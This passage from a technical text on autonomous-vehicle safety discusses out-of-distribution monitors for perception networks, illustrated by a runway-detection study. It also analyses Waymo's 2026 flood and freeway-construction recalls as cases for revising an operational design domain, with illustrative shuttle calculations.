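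Later work has focused on the fallback. Hodge and colleagues describe two systems, AESOP and FORTRESS, that use large pretrained models to choose or generate a fallback for a robot in an unfamiliar situation. Using either system would require separate evidence that its pretrained models are reliable.

### Three kinds of monitor on a landing aircraft

Another reply is to combine monitors so that each covers a weakness of the others. Dario and colleagues tried this on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They reserved the name "OOD monitor" for a check on the input alone. They called methods that use the network's features or outputs, including most of the scores in the literature, out-of-model-scope monitors, because either an unusual image or a fault in the network could trigger an alarm.

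They ran three monitors in sequence:

- The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a cone of permitted approaches, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. It could not check weather or lighting, because the data did not include them.
- The OOD monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images.
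- The out-of-model-scope monitor drew boxes round the network's internal values for correct detections and rejected values outside them.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, by a strict standard for how closely the predicted outline must match the runway. The table gives the results per 1,000 images, and its last column is calculated from the others.

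| Monitors | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| Domain and out-of-model-scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors' gains are nearly additive, so the monitors complement each other. Together the monitors reject about half of the errors. They also reject 311 correct outputs per 1,000, and the researchers conclude that this leaves too little availability for a safety-critical system.

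The last column is less encouraging. Together, the three monitors reject 408 images in every 1,000 and remove 97 errors, but rejecting 408 at random would have removed 82. The OOD monitor alone rejects 191 images and removes 41 errors, compared with 39 if the same number were rejected at random. Most of the fall in accepted errors therefore comes from using the network less often. The out-of-model-scope monitor is the exception, since it removes 40 errors, compared with 21 for random rejection of the same number of images.

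The results changed when they degraded the images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 816 images in 1,000. The OOD monitor rejected every image, which is the right response when a camera's images are that noisy. The out-of-model-scope monitor rejected only 47 of the 816 wrong outputs, but 85 of the 184 correct ones. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors are tied to the network and suffer from the same disturbances. This may be because the monitor examines the outlines that the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

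In the lightest fog, the network was wrong on 242 images in 1,000, only slightly more than in clear conditions. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 37% of the wrong outputs and 41% of the correct ones. The monitor was responding to the fog, which had little effect on the network's accuracy.

The OOD monitor was deliberately simple, and a stronger one might do better. The tests also used single synthetic images, whereas a landing aircraft has many frames in which to find the runway. Still, the study shows a sensible way to divide the work among monitors. The OOD monitor detects gross damage to the image, the out-of-model-scope monitor is useful on clear images, and the domain monitor checks quantities that the other two cannot measure. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering on conditions and images before checking the network's output.

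### The role that remains in a safety argument

A safety case sets out the claims that must hold for a system to be acceptably safe, with evidence for each. The evidence that the shuttle stays inside its ODD should come mainly from the instruments that measure the ODD's attributes, and the evidence that its pedestrian detector rarely fails there should come mainly from tests inside the ODD. An OOD detector can support both claims, but the experiments give no good reason to rely on it for either.

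An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can be useful for catching gross faults such as heavy sensor noise. The team can test this because it can list such faults and produce them on demand. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The shuttle's team might require the monitor to reject 99.9% of frames with a specified level of noise within half a second, while rejecting no more than 1 ordinary frame in 100,000.

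The detector can also find gaps in the data before the shuttle enters service. If the team runs it over new recordings from the loop, the frames it rejects are good candidates for labelling. A false alarm then takes up a few seconds of an annotator's time. Hodge and colleagues describe this use throughout development and suggest the frequency and accuracy of OOD detection as one of the criteria for releasing a system.

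The share of frames rejected over a day or week may be more informative than any single rejection. Suppose the shuttle normally rejects 1% of its frames, and the share rises to 3% over two weeks as the trees come into leaf. No single frame justifies stopping, but the trend is a reason to label some recent frames and measure the miss rate again. Guérin and colleagues mention a related definition, which counts a whole set of images as OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Applying that definition requires labels, which the team can produce overnight for a sample of frames but not in time for the shuttle to react to a pedestrian in the road.

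It is safest to give the OOD detector no credit in the failure-rate calculation. The team would then show that the shuttle meets its target of, say, 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 with the detector switched off. To claim that the detector catches 30% of misses, the team would need a representative sample of misses. Either way, the hazard analysis should include the unnecessary stops that the detector causes.

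## Failures in service and revising the domain

Once a vehicle carries passengers, it will meet conditions that its developers left out, detected too late or tested too little. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled about 3,800 vehicles twice in 2026, first over floodwater and then over freeway construction zones. Each time it also narrowed the domain by restricting where or when its cars could drive.

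### Three kinds of failure

To classify a failure, a team first checks whether the conditions were within the written domain. If they weren't, the domain was correct but nothing enforced it. If they were, the team checks whether the developers had deliberately included the condition that caused the failure. If nobody had considered that condition, the domain was incomplete. If the developers meant the vehicle to handle it, the system failed within its domain. The shuttle examples below are invented.

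| Kind of failure | Example from the shuttle | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Domain incomplete | Water from a blocked drain covers the lane, and no row mentions standing water | Add the attribute and a limit |
| Domain correct but not enforced | A cloudburst of 12 mm/h catches the shuttle between two bays | Get an earlier warning or widen the margin |
| Domain satisfied, but the system failed | The detector misses a student in a grey coat against a grey wall | Change the detector or the vehicle's response, and exclude the condition in the meantime |

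Telling the first kind from the third requires knowing what the developers intended, which is unclear when the domain is loosely worded. For example, "all rain" doesn't show whether its writer considered the water that rain leaves on the road.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), whose contents Waymo supplied. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

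Waymo said that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such a lane. Since the car had detected the hazard, the fault lay at least partly in how it responded. The report's field for the cause is blank, and the report does not mention a learned component. Either a hand-written speed rule or a trained planner could produce this behaviour.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed what the report calls the "approved scope of operation", in effect the operational design domain, to exclude conditions with a raised risk of encountering a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this through weather-related controls and map changes. This was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed the report in May.

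Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) defines a California domain that includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. It doesn't mention standing water. If the Texas domain had the same wording, the flooded road was within it. The car's reaction suggests that the developers had anticipated water on the road, so most likely the road was within the domain and the system failed.

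The other two readings remain possible. The interim remedy added missing limits, which would fit an incomplete domain. However, Waymo had suspended service in San Francisco in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. A similar limit may have existed in San Antonio and failed to take effect. The California statement allows Waymo to restrict operation in certain weather whenever it chooses, and the recall report doesn't give the restrictions that applied before the car reached the water.

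### Atlanta, one month later

On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told reporters that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). The car also got there before Waymo's other internal triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

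The Atlanta case is the clearest example of a correct limit that was not enforced in time. Waymo had already decided to keep its cars away from likely floods, but the storm developed faster than the signals the company relied on. However, the new limits concerned higher-speed roads. If the Atlanta car was on a slower street, they may not have applied to it, and the narrowed domain was still incomplete.

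The company's cars also carried passengers into the storm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that a journalist's 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, followed two groups of incidents described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to recall the vehicles, and began installing new software on 16 June.

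The report attributes the May incidents to cars that failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The classification depends on which of these happened and on whether a closed lane counts as part of the domain. California's published domain includes freeways but doesn't mention construction.

If the domain includes closed freeway lanes, the car was within its domain and the system failed. If it excludes them, nothing enforced the limit, because a car can't stay out of a construction zone that it doesn't recognise unless the zone is on its map. Waymo's remedy covers both possibilities. The updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one, and separate operational changes help to identify planned zones beforehand. As with the flooding recall, the cause field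 is blank and no learned component appears in the report.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction zone on a Bay Area freeway, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for earlier ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

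### Stalled cars in San Francisco

On 18 November, 58.7 mm of rain fell on central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918 and close to the city's average for the whole month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that at least five cars nevertheless stopped on flooded streets. Remote operators needed half an hour to move one of them, with a passenger inside, into the right-hand lane.

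Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m., after people posted videos of stopped cars. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls the cars "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water, and how to classify the incident depends on which it was. If the cars detected the water and stopped, they did what the San Antonio car should have done, although some blocked traffic. If they drove in and broke down, the earlier fault may have persisted on city streets.

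The published domain includes all rain, so it covered the storm. Waymo still judged the weather too severe for service, which means it was applying a narrower working limit, and it paused service too late for at least five cars. Without the cars' logs and the limit itself, nobody outside the company can tell whether the main failure was the late pause or the cars' behaviour in the water.

The following week Waymo acted earlier, pausing Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides. The company wrote in a blog post that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads" (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Lurie had advised residents to use that Monday for errands and holiday travel (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026), so the early pause took the cars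 away on the day people had most reason to travel.

### The revision procedure

The shuttle's team could revise its domain after a failure in six steps:

1. Record every exit from the domain, every reading close to a limit, and every occasion on which a remote operator steps in. Near-exits matter because they reveal a thin margin before anyone gets hurt.
2. Classify the cause from the logged conditions and the written domain.
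3. Narrow the domain at once, without waiting for the classification. Waymo added its flood restrictions four days before its safety board decided on a recall.
4. Collect data in the excluded conditions.
5. Verify the revised system, in the excluded conditions and in the rest of the domain.
6. Widen the domain again, in small steps.

Recording has to include events that cause no harm. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then moved on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

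The third and fourth steps work against each other. Once a fleet stays off flooded roads, it stops recording how its cars behave near them. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that Waymo needs data on such situations, and that collecting it will probably require a lot of driving, some of it with a person at the wheel. After the freeway ban, Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

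### What narrowing costs

Waymo paused its Atlanta service for a week, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Its San Antonio service had stopped in late April and was still suspended when the Atlanta pause began. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in the Bay Area for about ten weeks, until around the end of July, judging by *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). In November it stopped them again, both there and in its other markets.

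Freeways had allowed trips such as the 45-mile ride from San Francisco's City Hall to the airport in San Jose, according to Police1. Without them, routes, journey lengths and prices can change, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

Narrowing the domain can also move risk elsewhere. A car barred from the freeway takes city streets, where it passes more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. A team that bans one kind of road should therefore recalculate the average failure rate for the trips that remain.

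A small exclusion can take away little service. Suppose the shuttle brakes late for a student on a wet road with the sun 20 degrees above the horizon. The domain already excludes wet roads with the sun ahead and below 15 degrees, and the team raises that limit to 25 degrees the same evening. If the shuttle runs 2,500 hours a year and 30 of them fall in the newly excluded range, the university loses 1.2% of its service. These figures, like the others for the shuttle, are illustrative.

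### Why widening is slower

To regain those 30 hours, the team needs data from across the strip. The frames must show the sun between 15 and 25 degrees on a wet road, combined with the permitted values of every other attribute, including light and moderate rain, bright and dim skies, and cyclists as well as pedestrians. The team's original recordings may contain few of these combinations.

The failure-rate estimate also has to be revisited. At 500 independent encounters in a ten-hour day, the strip supplies only 1,500 a year, so collecting the 30,000 needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 there would take 20 years.

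The team could accept a weaker limit of 1 miss in 400 encounters in the strip. Showing this would take 1,200 encounters, or most of a year's supply. Because the strip accounts for 1.2% of encounters, it could then raise the average miss rate by up to 0.3 in 10,000. To keep the whole domain within 1 in 10,000, the team would have to show a miss rate of about 1 in 14,000 everywhere else, using about 42,000 encounters instead of 30,000. The students who cross on wet winter afternoons could also face a risk up to 25 times the overall target.

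If the team retrains the detector on the new data, it also has to repeat the old tests. It can do this without new driving by replaying recorded encounters that it hasn't used in development. Replay doesn't work for a change in driving behaviour, such as Waymo's new priorities around construction. Once a car brakes earlier, its cameras capture images that aren't in any recording, so the team needs simulation or new driving.

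Failures across a fleet are also less independent than they look, because cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same row of cones. Seven cars entering one closure would therefore count as roughly one encounter. To support a claim that cars enter at most 1 closure in 1,000, a developer would need to show that they had encountered about 3,000 different closures without entering any. The construction recall report lists the software changes but gives no failure rate or number of test closures, so an outsider can't judge how strong the evidence was when freeway driving resumed.

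A company can restrict its own cars within hours, but in California it may not extend their geographic area until the DMV has approved an amended application. The state's Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's passenger safety plan before the company can carry paying riders there. For one Waymo expansion, the DMV gave its approval in November 2025 and the commission in August 2026 (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). For an earlier expansion, the two approvals were only about two months apart. To return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

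A developer can widen one attribute of the domain and leave another narrow. In September 2026 Waymo opened in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. In late November it was still testing its cars in snow.
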